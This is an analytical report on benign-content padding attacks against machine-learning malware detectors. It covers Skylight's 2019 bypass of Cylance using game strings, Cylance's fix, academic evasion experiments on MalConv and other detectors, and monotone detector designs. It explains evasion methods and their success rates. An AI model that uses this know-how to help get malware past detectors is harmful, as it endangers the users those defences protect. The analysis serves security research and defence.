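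Cylance's patent, *Centroid for improving machine learning classification and info retrieval* (Luan, Wallace and Wolff, 2019), supports this part of the analysis. It describes using centroids to improve the classification of files as malicious or not. Skylight speculated that the product needed centroids because the network had made mistakes on certain programs, and adding exceptions was quicker than improving the network.

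Each centroid had a name, and Ashkenazy and Zini recognised one as the name of a popular online game. They withheld the game's title, Rocket League, until September.

### Why text strings were the easy features to add

Skylight first considered disguising malware as one of the exempted programs. It soon dropped the idea because getting close to a centroid would mean matching thousands of features, some of them extremely hard to change. The alternative was to find a few features that strongly affected the network's score and were easy to fake.

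Most features weren't easy to fake. Reducing the number of sections in a program, for instance, means restructuring that particular program without breaking it. But one part of the engine looked up every text string in a file (a run of readable characters, such as an error message or menu label) in a large table. Each match triggered an instruction that changed the feature vector, just as a timestamp did.

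Anyone can add a string to the end of a malware file without understanding how the malware works. Windows doesn't run extra data at the end of a program file, so the malware still works as before. This is like adding text below the sales pitch in a spam email.

Ashkenazy and Zini didn't know which strings to add, because Cylance's table held only hashes, which are numbers computed from the strings. They could check whether a given string was in the table, but they couldn't read the strings out of it. Lowd and Meek's passive spammer had much the same problem and needed a public source of text that would resemble legitimate email.

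The researchers took their text from a game on the exception list. They bought the game, extracted about 5 MB of text from its main program, and appended it to a copy of the well-known hacking tool Mimikatz that had one byte changed. The file's score rose from −852 to 999. They then removed every string that wasn't in Cylance's table, which reduced the added text to about 60 KB, and reported that the bypass still worked.

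### What the exception list explains

Many accounts of the bypass fail to distinguish the exception list from the network. SC Media's *Researchers bypass Cylance's AI-based AV solution* states as fact that the network's bias resulted from Cylance's programmers whitelisting the game. Vice likewise paraphrases Ashkenazy as saying that the real problem was the extra weight given to whitelisted programs. A reader could easily conclude from these accounts that the engine mistook the padded malware for the game and allowed it as an exception.

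In Skylight's account, however, the researchers used the exception list to decide where to look for strings, and the strings worked by changing the feature vector that the network scores. The results also fit this explanation better, because an exception either applies or doesn't, and the padded files received a wide range of scores. The WannaCry ransomware, for example, went from −1,000 to 545, while some other files got much better scores but were still flagged. A padded file also kept the malware's other properties, which should have left it far from the game's centroid. Skylight didn't report measuring that distance, however, or running the test with the exception list disabled.

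It is less clear why the network treated these strings as such strong evidence that a file was benign. Skylight guessed before its experiment that Cylance had first added an exception for the game and later retrained the network to classify the game correctly, which made the network favour strings of that kind. The experiment's success doesn't confirm this guess, because the strings would also have worked if the benign training files had simply included many games and the malicious ones few.

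Skylight's later tests suggest that the original account was too specific. In July it described a "peculiar bias towards a specific game", but in September it said that many other games worked just as well, and named Fortnite as one it had tried. It didn't say whether these games were also on the exception list. If they weren't, a network that had learned to trust text from games in general would be a simpler explanation than one retrained on Rocket League.

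Permeh's comments to Vice suggest the same thing, though he was speaking generally, before he had the details of the bypass. He said that the network learns the attributes of good files, and that it was "entirely possible that we overestimated the goodness of that". The spam filters had the same problem with words from legitimate email.

### The tests on malware

After the first success, Ashkenazy and Zini tried the strings on other hacking tools, then on the ten most common types of malware for May 2019, as listed by the Center for Internet Security, a non-profit organisation. According to SecurityWeek's *BlackBerry Cylance Downplays, Patches Antivirus Bypass*, the malware they tested included Emotet, Trickbot, Dridex and Zeus. The largest test used 384 malicious files from online repositories. The table combines the results in Skylight's post with those it gave to Vice, all on the scale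 from −1,000 to 1,000:

| Files | Score before | Score after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mimikatz with one byte changed | −852 | 999 | Passed |
| WannaCry | −1,000 | 545 | Passed |
| Ten common types of malware | Mostly close to −1,000 | Mostly benign | All ten passed, according to Skylight |
| 384 files, strings added once | −920 on average | 630 on average | About 84% passed |
| 384 files, strings added several times | −920 on average | 750 on average | 88.54% passed |

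(Vice gives −799 and 998 for Mimikatz, perhaps because it was a different copy.)

The last figure corresponds to 340 of the 384 files. Skylight rounds it up to "close to 90%" in its summary. SC Media reported that the product missed almost 90% of the files, without mentioning that the strings had to be repeated to reach that rate. Adding the strings once got roughly 320 files through.

The percentages would be misleading if the product had already been missing many of these files before Skylight modified them. Skylight's text doesn't give that number, but the averages limit it. No score can be lower than −1, so an average of −0.92 means that at most about 8% of the files scored above zero. If the product's detection threshold was near zero, it was already missing at most about 30 files, and the padding must have changed the verdict on at least three quarters of the sample.

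Repetition helped, and the way the engine built its feature vector may explain why. Each matching string raises or lowers some of the numbers, so repeating it could move them further. Suppose the strings change the features from $x$ to $x+\delta$. The first matrix then produces

$$A(x+\delta)=Ax+A\delta$$

The second term is the same whatever malware the strings are attached to. If it is large enough, it outweighs the malware's own contribution to the 256 intermediate values, and the score depends almost entirely on the strings. This would also explain how one list of strings could work on hundreds of unrelated files. Skylight didn't test this possible explanation, though, and the engine's rescaling of the features before this step would make the real calculation more complicated.

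The squashing function makes it hard to tell from the scores how much padding a file needed. If the final squashing function was a hyperbolic tangent, which would fit the range of −1 to 1, Mimikatz's unsquashed score rose from about −1.3 to 4.9. A fifth of that increase would have brought it to zero, so the strings were far more than that file needed. But 44 of the 384 files were still flagged even after Skylight repeated the strings.

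Ashkenazy and Zini also ran padded files on virtual machines protected by the product, and the product didn't stop the malware once it started to act. This matters because an antivirus product can miss a file and still block its behaviour. But Skylight doesn't say how many files it ran, or which of the product's other protections were switched on.

### Comparisons that Skylight didn't make

Skylight's tests were enough for its goal of breaking a product, but they are less useful for finding out what the network had learned.

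The most important missing test is adding the same amount of text from ordinary programs, such as a word processor or a printer driver. If that text had worked equally well, the network would have been treating text from commercial software in general as evidence that a file was safe, and the exception list would have been just a lucky hint. If it had had no effect, the case for a special bias towards games would be much stronger.

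Adding text to a file also changes its size and its entropy, a measure of how random its contents are, regardless of which strings are added. Permeh told Vice that the engine considered both. Five megabytes of game text would affect them, but 60 KB of recognised strings still worked, so these changes are unlikely to explain most of the effect. A test with 60 KB of unrecognised strings from the same game, of which Skylight had plenty, would have settled the question.

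Skylight doesn't say how it picked its 384 files, and online malware repositories often hold many variants of the same program. If many of the files were close variants, the 84% figure comes from fewer than 384 independent cases. Skylight predicted that the same process would work on other products that relied heavily on machine learning, and Ashkenazy named Deep Instinct and Endgame as likely candidates, but Skylight didn't test any other company's product.

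### "Universal" or "in certain circumstances"

Skylight called its method a universal bypass. BlackBerry Cylance (2019) rejected the term in its July 21 reply. The company said the technique bypassed one of the product's anti-malware components "in certain circumstances", and pointed out that the product also had memory defence, script control and device control.

Skylight had defined "universal" as meaning that the method could be applied to almost any malicious program without tailoring it to that program. The results largely support this, though the word is wrong if read literally, since even in the best case more than a tenth of the files were still caught. The vendor's wording is harder to defend. *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), published by the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that issues warnings about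 software flaws, gives success rates of about 85% from the researchers and 50% from Cylance's internal tests.

Nobody has published the details of the internal tests, so the gap is hard to explain. Cylance might have used different malware, fewer repetitions of the strings, or a stricter definition of success. The gap hardly matters for security, because an attacker needs only one file that works and can try several on a private copy of the product. CERT/CC concluded that an attacker would need little effort on either figure.

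The vendor's point about the other components was stronger, since padding succeeds only if no other check catches the file. Skylight's tests on virtual machines suggest that the other checks didn't help, at least for the files and settings it tried. Permeh told Vice that the product did use signatures and hand-written rules, but that the AI took precedence. If so, a benign score from the network could let a file through even when another method would have flagged it.

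Ashkenazy blamed the failures on the lack of a second check, and Skylight recommended combining machine learning with older methods. Those methods have the opposite weakness, since a signature can miss a file after a tiny change to the payload. Skylight noted that Cylance's network had recognised Mimikatz after a one-byte change, which Skylight claimed was enough to fool more than half of competing products. However, material added around the payload could mislead the network.

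Finding the strings took skill and full access to a copy of the product. Skylight had the detector on its own machine and could examine the table of strings directly, whereas Lowd and Meek's best search required a spammer to send more than 60,000 test messages to somebody else's filter. Once Skylight had a list, anyone who obtained it could pad malware they already had, without skill or access to the product. CERT/CC emphasised this risk from unsophisticated attackers. Because customers shared the same model, which Permeh said Cylance retrained only about every six months, a list could stay useful for a long time.

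### Publication without notice

Cylance learned of the problem on July 18, the day Skylight published it. Security researchers usually tell a company privately first, so that it can fix a flaw before criminals hear of it. Loeb (2019), in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*, asked how much credibility Skylight had lost by skipping this step. He noted that giving notice also avoids the appearance of a conflict of interest, such as a bet against the company's shares. BlackBerry Cylance ended its reply by encouraging researchers to contact it directly.

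Ashkenazy told SearchSecurity that he and Zini hadn't regarded the bypass as a software vulnerability, and that their real subject was the idea of relying on AI alone. They initially withheld the game's name and the list of strings, and they gave Cylance the technical details after publication. This reduced the risk but didn't remove it, because the post explained the approach well enough for another capable team to repeat the work.

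This was arguably not an ordinary vulnerability, because the software did what its programmers intended and the fault lay in what the network had learned. CERT/CC nevertheless issued a vulnerability note, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA directed users to it in *Cylance Antivirus Vulnerability* (2019). But the note had no severity score or CVE ID, the standard public identifier for a software flaw. Spring and Galyardt, who wrote the note, later worked with colleagues on *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021), which examines what would happen if flaws in machine-learning systems received CVE IDs as other flaws do.

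### The three-part fix

Three days after Skylight's post, BlackBerry Cylance announced that it had fixed the problem for files scored on its servers and would release an update for customers' computers within days. The company described three changes.

The first was a set of anti-tampering controls in the parser, the part of the engine that reads a file and extracts its features. The controls were supposed to detect manipulated features and keep them from affecting the score, but the company didn't say how they worked. A check for this particular list of strings would be quick to add but easy to evade, and Ashkenazy predicted that a hasty blacklist would be bypassed. It would be harder to evade a control that looked for any large block of text outside the working parts of a program, but some legitimate programs also carry extra data there.

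Second, the company said it had strengthened the model to detect when certain features became "proportionally overweight". This change seems aimed at strings that outweigh everything else in the file, and it resembles the check on the distribution of feature values that Microsoft's researchers had proposed for spam. It should work best against the crudest padding, especially the repeated strings. An attacker might respond with fewer but stronger strings, as Lowd and Meek's Best-N search did with words.

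The third change was to remove the features "most susceptible to tampering". This addresses the problem more directly, because a string that no longer affects the feature vector can't make a file look benign. But those features presumably helped the model classify files. Ashkenazy argued that Cylance must have been getting false positives on games, and that it would be hard to retrain the network without bringing the false positives back or losing accuracy. Permeh had expected retraining to be quick. BlackBerry Cylance published no false-positive rates from before and after the fix, so outsiders couldn't tell who was right.

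Ashkenazy thought a thorough repair would require selecting the features again, with much less reliance on strings, then retraining the model and validating it carefully. He also suggested giving the exception list less weight, although he said the list wasn't what had let the padded files through. BlackBerry Cylance's three changes, as the company described them, reduced how much benign content could help a file pass but didn't eliminate the effect. A monotone detector would eliminate it, because adding a feature can never lower the detector's harm score.

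### Whether the fix worked

Cylance told CERT/CC that it had "fully remediated" the vulnerability and deployed the patch to customers automatically. According to CERT/CC's August 1 note, any affected product connected to Cylance's servers since July 21 should have received the patch.

On September 7, Skylight reported that the bypass still worked on the home edition, Cylance Smart Antivirus. Cylance had told Skylight that the business edition was fixed, but Skylight couldn't verify this and asked readers with access to check. Both reports could be true if Cylance meant only its business customers, and its public announcement mentioned only CylancePROTECT. But home users were still exposed nearly seven weeks after that announcement. Skylight published its list of strings the same day, which made the attack easier against a product it said was still vulnerable.

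Later that month, BlackBerry Cylance's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019) reported a test of the business edition. At the company's request, SE Labs, a firm that tests security products, collected widespread malware from several families and modified it to try to get past the updated CylancePROTECT. The firm used Skylight's technique and others an attacker might reasonably try. According to BlackBerry Cylance, the product's machine-learning features detected every modified file.

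This is decent evidence that the original trick had stopped working. The vendor paid for or at least requested the test and wrote the summary itself, but inventing a result would have been a considerable risk, because anyone with the product and Skylight's published strings could check it. It is harder to judge how well the product handled other padding, because the summary doesn't describe the additional techniques or give the number of files. Even if the files were a fair sample of what attackers would try, the true failure rate could be as high as 14% if the product caught all of 20 files, or 1% if it caught all of 300, at the usual 95% confidence level. The summary also gives no figures for false positives.

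A determined attacker would have analysed the updated model to find features that now made it more likely to classify a file as benign. Nothing in the summary suggests that SE Labs did this. Lowd and Meek's retraining experiment had the same limitation.

CERT/CC expected that a new analysis would find another way past the patched product. It accepted that the patch should stop Skylight's strings and make similar attacks harder to find, but wrote that the remaining features "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering". It based this on the network's similarity to others that researchers had fooled, such as those used for facial recognition. The inference is reasonable, but "almost certainly" is strong for an argument by analogy. Someone attacking an image classifier can change any pixel slightly, whereas someone altering a program has to keep it running. CERT/CC acknowledged that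 it knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of program files makes deception harder.

It advised customers to add other layers of protection, such as scanning files at the mail server or web proxy. It told developers to keep using signatures and rules alongside machine learning, and to test their models with publicly available attack tools. This advice was sensible regardless of how strong the prediction about the remaining features was, because customers could not check the new model themselves.

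### What became of the product

BlackBerry agreed in December 2024 to sell Cylance's endpoint security business to Arctic Wolf, a security company, for $160 million in cash before adjustments, according to Data Centre Solutions' *Arctic Wolf to acquire Cylance*. That was about a ninth of what BlackBerry had paid. Arctic Wolf (2025) announced on February 3, 2025 that the sale was complete. CylancePROTECT became Aurora Protect that April, according to Arctic Wolf's *Aurora Endpoint Security console and platform services release notes*. BlackBerry had stopped taking new orders for the home edition through its online shop, according to Cylance's support page.

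Skylight's scores are for the model Cylance was shipping in mid-2019. At the retraining rate Permeh described, the company would have replaced that model many times by now, so the scores don't show how Aurora Protect would handle the same strings.

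## Experiments on other malware detectors given added benign content

Skylight predicted that padding would work on other machine-learning antivirus products, but it tested only Cylance's. Academic researchers had already begun similar experiments on detectors they could train or download. Their results suggest that Cylance's product was easy to fool but not uniquely vulnerable. Adding benign content got malware past several other learned detectors, though the share of files that passed ranged from almost none to more than 90%. Much of the difference seems to come from how much content the researchers added and whether they could choose it by watching the detector's response.

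### Where a program file has room

A Windows program file starts with headers and a table of its sections, followed by the sections, which hold the code and data. Windows uses the table to determine which parts of the file to load into memory. Bytes after the last section aren't in the table, so they don't affect how the program runs. A new section that the code never uses has no effect either, and nor does material placed in the gaps that compilers leave between sections. The file also lists its imports, which are the Windows functions that the program may call. Adding a function to this list does nothing unless the program calls it.

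Existing code is much harder to alter. Kolosnjaji, Demontis and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Malware Binaries* that changing a single byte can break a program.

Even adding content to a program sometimes breaks it. Anderson, Kharkar and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning*, ran ten malware files after making changes that should have been harmless, and two no longer worked. Some malware breaks the rules of the file format on purpose, which can make editing software mishandle it. Spencer, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Dissecting Malware in the Wild*, found that adding a section broke about one file in five, probably because of a fault in their tool. A broken file is no use to an attacker even if it gets past a detector, so an evasion rate can be too high if nobody checked that the malware still ran.

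### How MalConv reads a file

Most of these experiments attacked MalConv, a neural network that Raff and colleagues built for research. MalConv takes up to 2 MB of a file's raw bytes as input and learns features from them, whereas Cylance's engine scored a list of chosen properties.

It converts each byte into eight numbers and divides the file into blocks of 500 bytes. It then applies 128 learned filters to every block, and for each filter it keeps only the strongest response found anywhere in the file. If $b_t$ is block number $t$ and $f_j(b_t)$ is the response of filter $j$ to it, the network keeps

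$$h_j=\max_t f_j(b_t)$$

and computes the probability of malware from $h_1,\dots,h_{128}$. A full-length file has about 4,200 blocks, of which at most 128 can affect the verdict, as Suciu, Coull and Johns (2018) point out in *Exploring Adversarial Examples in Malware Detection*.

Blocks added at the end leave the earlier ones unchanged (apart from a partly filled last block), so they can raise these 128 values but not lower them. Padding therefore works only if a higher value for some filter makes the file look more benign and an added block triggers that filter more strongly than anything already in the file. Adding an identical block a second time has no further effect. Repetition did help against Cylance's engine, where each matching string changed the features again.

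Anderson and colleagues attacked a detector closer to Cylance's. It classified files with a large set of decision trees, using features such as header fields, section names, imports, the number of readable strings and the frequency of each byte value. Added content can change such a detector's verdict by introducing a benign feature or by altering the overall byte frequencies, so a successful attack might not depend on any feature taken from a harmless program.

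### Random bytes, benign content and optimised bytes

Researchers have padded malware with random bytes, content copied from harmless programs, and bytes optimised against the model. Only the copied content is benign-feature padding. The random bytes are a control for whether any addition of that length would have evaded the detector.

The attacker optimises bytes using the model's gradients, which indicate how a small change to each input would change the score. The resulting bytes needn't resemble any real program. In one successful example that Kolosnjaji and colleagues examined, the attack repeated a few byte values. Such a result shows that some added bytes can make the model misclassify malware, but it doesn't show that bytes from ordinary software would.

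The literature does not always distinguish benign content from optimised bytes. *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) describes an attacker adding "benign features" that overwhelm MalConv's verdict, but the bytes in its test were optimised.

Kolosnjaji and colleagues trained their own copy of MalConv on half of a collection of 13,195 files and attacked it with 200 malware files. When they added 10,000 optimised bytes to the end of each file, 60% evaded detection, while random bytes had little effect. They didn't try benign content. Kreuk, Barak and colleagues (2018) also used optimised bytes in *Deceiving End-to-End Deep Learning Malware Detectors using Adversarial Examples*, and found that the same sequence could work in different files and malware families. Up to 1,000 bytes were enough in 99% of cases, according to Kozák and Jureček (2025) in *Effectiveness of Adversarial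 Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks*.

Suciu and colleagues compared all three kinds of addition on the same detectors. They used three copies of MalConv, each trained on a different collection, and picked 400 files that the detector under attack had correctly identified as malware. The table shows the share that passed after they added 10,000 bytes to each file:

| Files used to train MalConv | Random bytes | Benign content | Optimised bytes |
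|---|---|---|---|
| 8,598 | 0% | 9% | 1% |
| 900,000 | 0% | 2% | 33% |
| 12.5 million | 0% | 1% | 71% |

Benign content worked best on the model with the least training data, but even then only about 36 of the 400 files evaded detection. Optimised bytes worked best on the model with the most data. A researcher who tested only optimised bytes would have concluded that more training data made MalConv easier to fool, the opposite of the conclusion from testing only benign content.

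Kolosnjaji and colleagues had much more success with optimised bytes on a small training set, but they adjusted the bytes in up to 20 rounds, while the attack in the table adjusted them only once.

The test may have understated what benign content can do. Ten thousand bytes fill only 20 of MalConv's blocks, which had to compete with up to 1,980 blocks already in the malware. Suciu and colleagues also copied the bytes from the beginning of harmless files, because the headers there have the most influence on MalConv. A header normally starts at the beginning of a block, but when it is added to the end of another file it usually starts partway through one, which could have made it harder for the filters to detect.

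### Larger additions and repeated attempts

In *Binary Black-box Evasion Attacks Against Deep Learning-based Static Malware Detectors*, Ebrahimi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) used 6,307 malware files in eight categories and allowed additions of up to 40% of each file's size. For the viruses, that came to about 66 KB on average.

Researchers compared adding random bytes and benign content with two more elaborate attacks. One selected byte sequences that lowered the detector's score. The other, MalRNN, was a small language model trained on 4,329 harmless Windows programs to generate similar bytes. It used only the detector's verdicts. The targets included MalConv and ConvNet, a deeper network from the antivirus company Avast.

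| Detector | Random bytes | Benign content | Sequences chosen by score | MalRNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 12.3% | 39.4% | 69.5% | 73.2% |
| ConvNet | 34.0% | 36.6% | 40.0% | 72.0% |

For MalConv, benign content raised the evasion rate 27 percentage points more than random bytes did, which is reasonable evidence that material from harmless programs lowered the network's malware score. For ConvNet, the difference was less than three points. Nearly all the files that passed ConvNet with benign content might also have passed with random bytes, so its 36.6% evasion rate is little evidence about the effect of benign padding. ConvNet was also a weak detector, with an AUC of 70.4%, meaning it scored a random malware file higher than a random harmless file only about 70% of the time.

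The 39.4% for MalConv is far above the 1% or 2% that Suciu and colleagues found with their larger training sets. Ebrahimi and colleagues usually made bigger additions, and they took benign content from sections throughout the harmless programs. They also kept trying random or benign additions until a file passed or they reached a limit. Allowing several attempts raises the success rate for random bytes as well as benign content.

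They also report that benign content got 96% of files past a non-negative network, a type of detector designed to make this impossible. They don't explain how this happened, which is another reason to treat their results with some caution.

### Benign content chosen with feedback

In the spam experiments, attackers who could test messages against the filter needed far fewer words than those who guessed. *Functionality-preserving Black-box Optimization of Adversarial Windows Malware* (2020) applies the same principle to program files with an attack program called GAMMA. GAMMA uses the detector's responses to choose which sections of harmless programs to add, searching for a combination that lowers the detector's score, with a penalty for adding too much.

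When Kozák and Jureček ran GAMMA against MalConv, about 36% of 5,506 modified malware files evaded it. With MAB-Malware, a program by Song and colleagues that can also rename sections and make other changes, they got 91% of files past MalConv and 75% past a detector that used chosen features. Song and colleagues had reported similar rates for the two detectors, 97.7% and 74.4%, and a rate of 48.3% against commercial antivirus products.

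After each success, MAB-Malware removes any unnecessary changes, so its results indicate which ones were needed to evade detection. According to Spencer and colleagues, most of its successes against MalConv came from benign content at the end of the file. This is the best evidence that padding can defeat MalConv at scale, provided the attacker can keep testing files. The 48.3% figure for commercial products is harder to interpret because it covers every type of change.

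Padding worked less well in Spencer and colleagues' own test. They started with 100 malware files, discarded those that MalConv already classified as benign, and tried one type of change at a time for 20 rounds. Adding bytes at the end of the file had very little success, and changing the DOS header worked best.

Every Windows program starts with a DOS header, most of which matters only to the old MS-DOS operating system. *Explaining Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning to Adversarial Malware Binaries* (Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues, 2019) used a method called integrated gradients to estimate how much each part of a file contributed to MalConv's verdict, and found that the network gave weight to this header. Changing only the header let more than 86% of files evade MalConv, according to Kozák and Jureček. This attack replaces bytes instead of adding them, so it isn't padding. But it shows that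 MalConv relied on surface features, since the altered bytes have nothing to do with whether a program is malicious.

### Small edits to a thousand malware files

The most favourable results for learned detectors come from *Static Malware Detection & Subterfuge* (2018), in which Fleshman, Raff and colleagues compared two such detectors with four commercial antivirus products. Licence terms prevented them from naming the products. They trained both detectors on about 2 million files. One was MalConv, and the other looked for a million short byte sequences, known as n-grams.

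In one experiment, researchers made up to ten random edits to each of 1,000 malware files, stopping early if the file evaded detection. The edits included renaming a section, appending bytes and adding an unused import, none of which should change what the program does. Only 3 files got past the n-gram model and 20 past MalConv, while 783 got past the worst commercial product and 130 past the best. The few files that got past the learned models had scored close to the detection threshold before any edits.

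This is good evidence that the learned detectors, unlike some signatures, didn't depend on one exact detail. But Fleshman and colleagues excluded products advertised as mainly machine learning, so the comparison doesn't cover products like Cylance's.

The detectors also differed in strictness. The n-gram model flagged 7.9% of harmless files and MalConv 9.3%, whereas two of the commercial products flagged only 0.6% and 1.5%. A detector that is allowed many false positives can more easily keep catching edited malware. Strictness can't explain the whole difference, though, because the product that missed 783 files flagged 5.7% of harmless ones.

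In a second experiment, which was closer to padding, Fleshman and colleagues found the region of each malware file that mattered most to the n-gram model and overwrote up to 2,048 bytes there with bytes from a harmless file. Both learned models had been trained on such files, labeled "benign". The change had almost no effect on either model, and only 0.13% of files got past the n-gram model.

Fleshman and colleagues' experiment supports the conclusion that the evidence MalConv used to detect malware was spread across the file, and that a small piece of benign content couldn't outweigh it. Their broader conclusion, that "simply adding bytes from benign programs is not sufficient to evade" such detectors, is too broad because they replaced bytes instead of adding them and changed less than 0.5% of each file on average. Ebrahimi and colleagues later got 39.4% of files past MalConv with additions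 of up to 40%.

The same detectors did badly when Fleshman and colleagues hid malicious code inside harmless programs. MalConv flagged 18.8% of the 13,560 infected programs, only 1.2 percentage points more than before the infection. The n-gram model's detection rate rose by 0.4 points, while the best commercial product's rose by 22.1.

The technique built the malicious code largely from instructions already in the program, so there was little new for a detector to detect. The detectors' failure therefore doesn't prove that a harmless program's contents can mask a payload. When Fleshman and colleagues trained an n-gram model specifically to recognise infected programs, it was right 97.6% of the time. The original detectors seem to have failed mainly because they were trained on too few examples of this technique.

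Malware also appears inside ordinary programs outside the laboratory. Ebrahimi and colleagues note that backdoors, which give an attacker remote access to a computer, often come embedded in harmless software. The attacker may do this only to get people to install the backdoor, not to evade detection, but a detector still has to classify a payload surrounded by benign content.

### Why random edits are a weak test

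Fleshman and colleagues' main experiment shows that few random edits fool the learned detectors. An attacker doesn't have to choose at random.

Suppose a detector adds up the effects of many small features, and each addition raises or lowers the score by an amount $w$ with equal probability. After $n$ random additions, most of the effects cancel, and the score typically changes by only $\sqrt{n}\,w$. An attacker who picks only additions that lower the score can reduce it by $nw$.

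With $w=0.01$ and $n=100$, random additions typically change the score by 0.1, while chosen additions change it by 1. If a malware file scores 0.5 above the threshold, 100 random additions have about a 1 in 3.5 million chance of getting it past the detector, but 50 well-chosen additions are enough. A researcher could therefore test thousands of files with random additions, see no failures, and still have a detector that is easy to evade.

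In experiments on real detectors, content chosen to evade detection worked much better than random content. Adding 10,000 random bytes got no files past the MalConv model with the most training data, while adding 10,000 optimised bytes got 71% past it. Adding random dictionary words made the Hotmail filters more likely to catch spam, but nine chosen words could get the median spam message past one of them.

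Fleshman and colleagues tried a learning program that chose the edits, and it made no difference. But it could choose only the type of edit, such as adding bytes or renaming a section, and the details were largely random. Anderson and colleagues, who developed this method, found that it barely did better than random edits. For a general malware collection, 24% of files got past their feature-based detector with the learning program and 23% with random edits. For ransomware, the figures were 12% and 9%.

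Those rates are much higher than the 2% for MalConv in Fleshman and colleagues' test, but they don't prove that detectors using chosen features are easier to fool than those using raw bytes, because the tests used different edits. Packing, which compresses a program and hides its contents until it runs, was the most common successful edit in three of Anderson and colleagues' four collections. Fleshman and colleagues had to exclude it from their random edits because it didn't work properly in their setup.

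Packing alone lowered MalConv's malware detection rate from 97.2% to 92.2%, but raised the share of harmless files it flagged from 9.3% to 31.9%. Most of the packed files in the training data were malware, and MalConv had apparently learned to treat packing itself as a warning sign. Legitimate companies also pack their software to make downloads smaller and protect their code.

### Added imports in 2026

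MalConv is an old research model, and most of these experiments date from 2018 to 2021, so their evasion rates don't show how a current product would perform. More recently, in *Learning to Look Benign* (2026), Dautartas, Kurasova and colleagues added imports to malware. For this experiment, they built a detector that judged a program only by its list of imports.

Their collection contained 3,799 Windows files, including 678 malware files and five categories of harmless software, such as office tools and security tools. The detector combined four classifiers and recognised 87.5% of the malware. For each malware file, the attack first identified the harmless category that it most resembled, then added imports to make the resemblance stronger. The table shows how much malware the detector still caught, averaged over 20 repetitions:

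| Imports added | Random imports | Most common imports in the category | Imports chosen by a trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| 5 | 87.2% | 83.7% | 75.0% |
| 20 | 87.2% | 69.0% | 30.0% |
| 50 | 85.3% | 49.5% | 5.4% |

The most common imports are the closest equivalent to a passive spammer's word list, since an attacker can choose them from examples of harmless software without access to the detector. Adding twenty of them reduced detection by more than 18 points. Adding random imports had almost no effect, so a longer list alone does not explain the drop, and this is a clear example of benign-feature padding.

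The drop to 30% required a better-informed attacker, who knows which features the detector uses and has similar training data. The model that chose the imports trained partly on examples of harmless programs and partly against a copy of the detector, which the researchers had built from the detector's outputs. Results varied widely between repetitions, with a standard deviation of 18 percentage points at 20 imports.

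For every figure in the table, Dautartas and colleagues changed only the feature vectors, which are lists of ones and zeros recording which of 2,713 functions each file imports. They added imports by changing zeros to ones, and never removed any. In principle an attacker can also add imports to a real program, but the researchers didn't build working malware for these results.

Dautartas and colleagues rebuilt ten real malware files with 50 added imports each and submitted them to VirusTotal, a website that scans files with about 70 antivirus engines. The average number of engines that flagged a file fell from 48.7 to 22.3, though at least 12 engines still flagged each file. They explain why the rebuilt programs should still work, but they don't report running them.

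Dautartas and colleagues took the fall in detections as confirmation that the attack carries over to commercial engines. But rebuilding a file's import list also changes its structure, which could stop a signature from matching regardless of which imports are added. In 2018, Anderson and colleagues had seen a larger fall on VirusTotal from random edits alone, from a median of 54 detections to 16 out of 65 engines. Dautartas and colleagues would have needed to rebuild the same ten files with 50 random imports and submit those too to find out whether the benign imports mattered.

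## Detectors designed so that added content cannot lower the harm score

Padding works only if adding benign content can lower the harm score. Retraining on padded spam and Cylance's three-part fix made certain additions less useful to an attacker, but couldn't guarantee that others would fail. Several research groups have instead built detectors for which they can prove that no addition, or no addition below a certain size, will help the attacker.

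### A two-line proof

Let $x$ list the features of an input, with a 1 for each feature that is present and a 0 for each that is absent. Write $x \le x'$ if $x'$ has every feature that $x$ has, and possibly more. A detector with harm score $f$ is monotone if

$$x \le x' \;\Rightarrow\; f(x)\le f(x')$$

Suppose the detector blocks everything that scores at least $\tau$, and that it blocks $x$. An attacker who can only add features ends up with some $x' \ge x$, and then

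$$f(x')\ge f(x)\ge \tau$$

so the detector blocks $x'$ too.

*Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (Incer, Theodorides and colleagues, 2018) proposed defending malware detectors by designing them so that adding features cannot lower the harm score. This holds however many features the attacker adds, even if the attacker knows every detail of the detector. An experiment can't establish this, because it only shows that the attacks tested didn't work.

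In the earlier worked example, two benign words lowered the sales pitch's score from 9 to 3, just under the threshold. A monotone version of that filter must set the negative weights to zero. The score stays at 9 however many benign words the spammer adds, so the filter still blocks the message.

The filter also blocks the pharmacist's message, because that message has the same features as the sales pitch, with ordinary words added. Raising the threshold above 9 would let the message through, but it would also let through the bare sales pitch. A monotone filter can separate the two only if it uses a feature that the spam has and the pharmacist's message lacks, such as a link to a known spam site.

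### Where the guarantee stops

The proof covers changes to features, but attackers change files and emails. In *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) point out that the features must also be monotone, meaning that none may decrease when an attacker adds content to the file.

A feature that measures a proportion can fall when content is added. If 3 of the 30 words in an email are typical of spam, the proportion is 10%, and adding 30 ordinary words cuts it to 5%. A detector whose score rises with that proportion is monotone in its features, but padding still lowers the score.

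EMBER, a widely used set of several thousand features for Windows programs, includes proportions of this kind. Gimenez and colleagues trained detectors on it and ran eight attacks on 200 malware files that each detector had caught. Making the detectors monotone did not help. Ordinary boosted decision trees still caught 75.0% of the files under all eight attacks, and monotone ones caught 73.5%. For neural networks, the figures were 82.0% without the constraint and 71.5% with it.

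Gimenez and colleagues also chose 40 features by hand that an attacker would find hard to lower, such as the number of sections in a program. No attack got past either monotone model trained on these features, but both were poor detectors, with AUCs of 69.0% and 76.2% (guessing would give 50%). An ordinary random forest trained on the same features resisted the attacks on 98.5% of the files and had an AUC of 94.6%. This looks like a much better trade-off, and they preferred it. However, the 98.5% was measured against only these eight attacks, which had a minute each, while the monotone models' resistance follows from the proof as long as the attacker can't lower any of the 40 features.

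The proof also doesn't cover removals. A spammer who writes "vi@gra" has removed a bad word, and a malware author who packs a program hides most of its features. One response to packing is to watch the program run. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* applies the constraint to a log of the program's actions, so that new entries cannot lower the estimated probability of malware.

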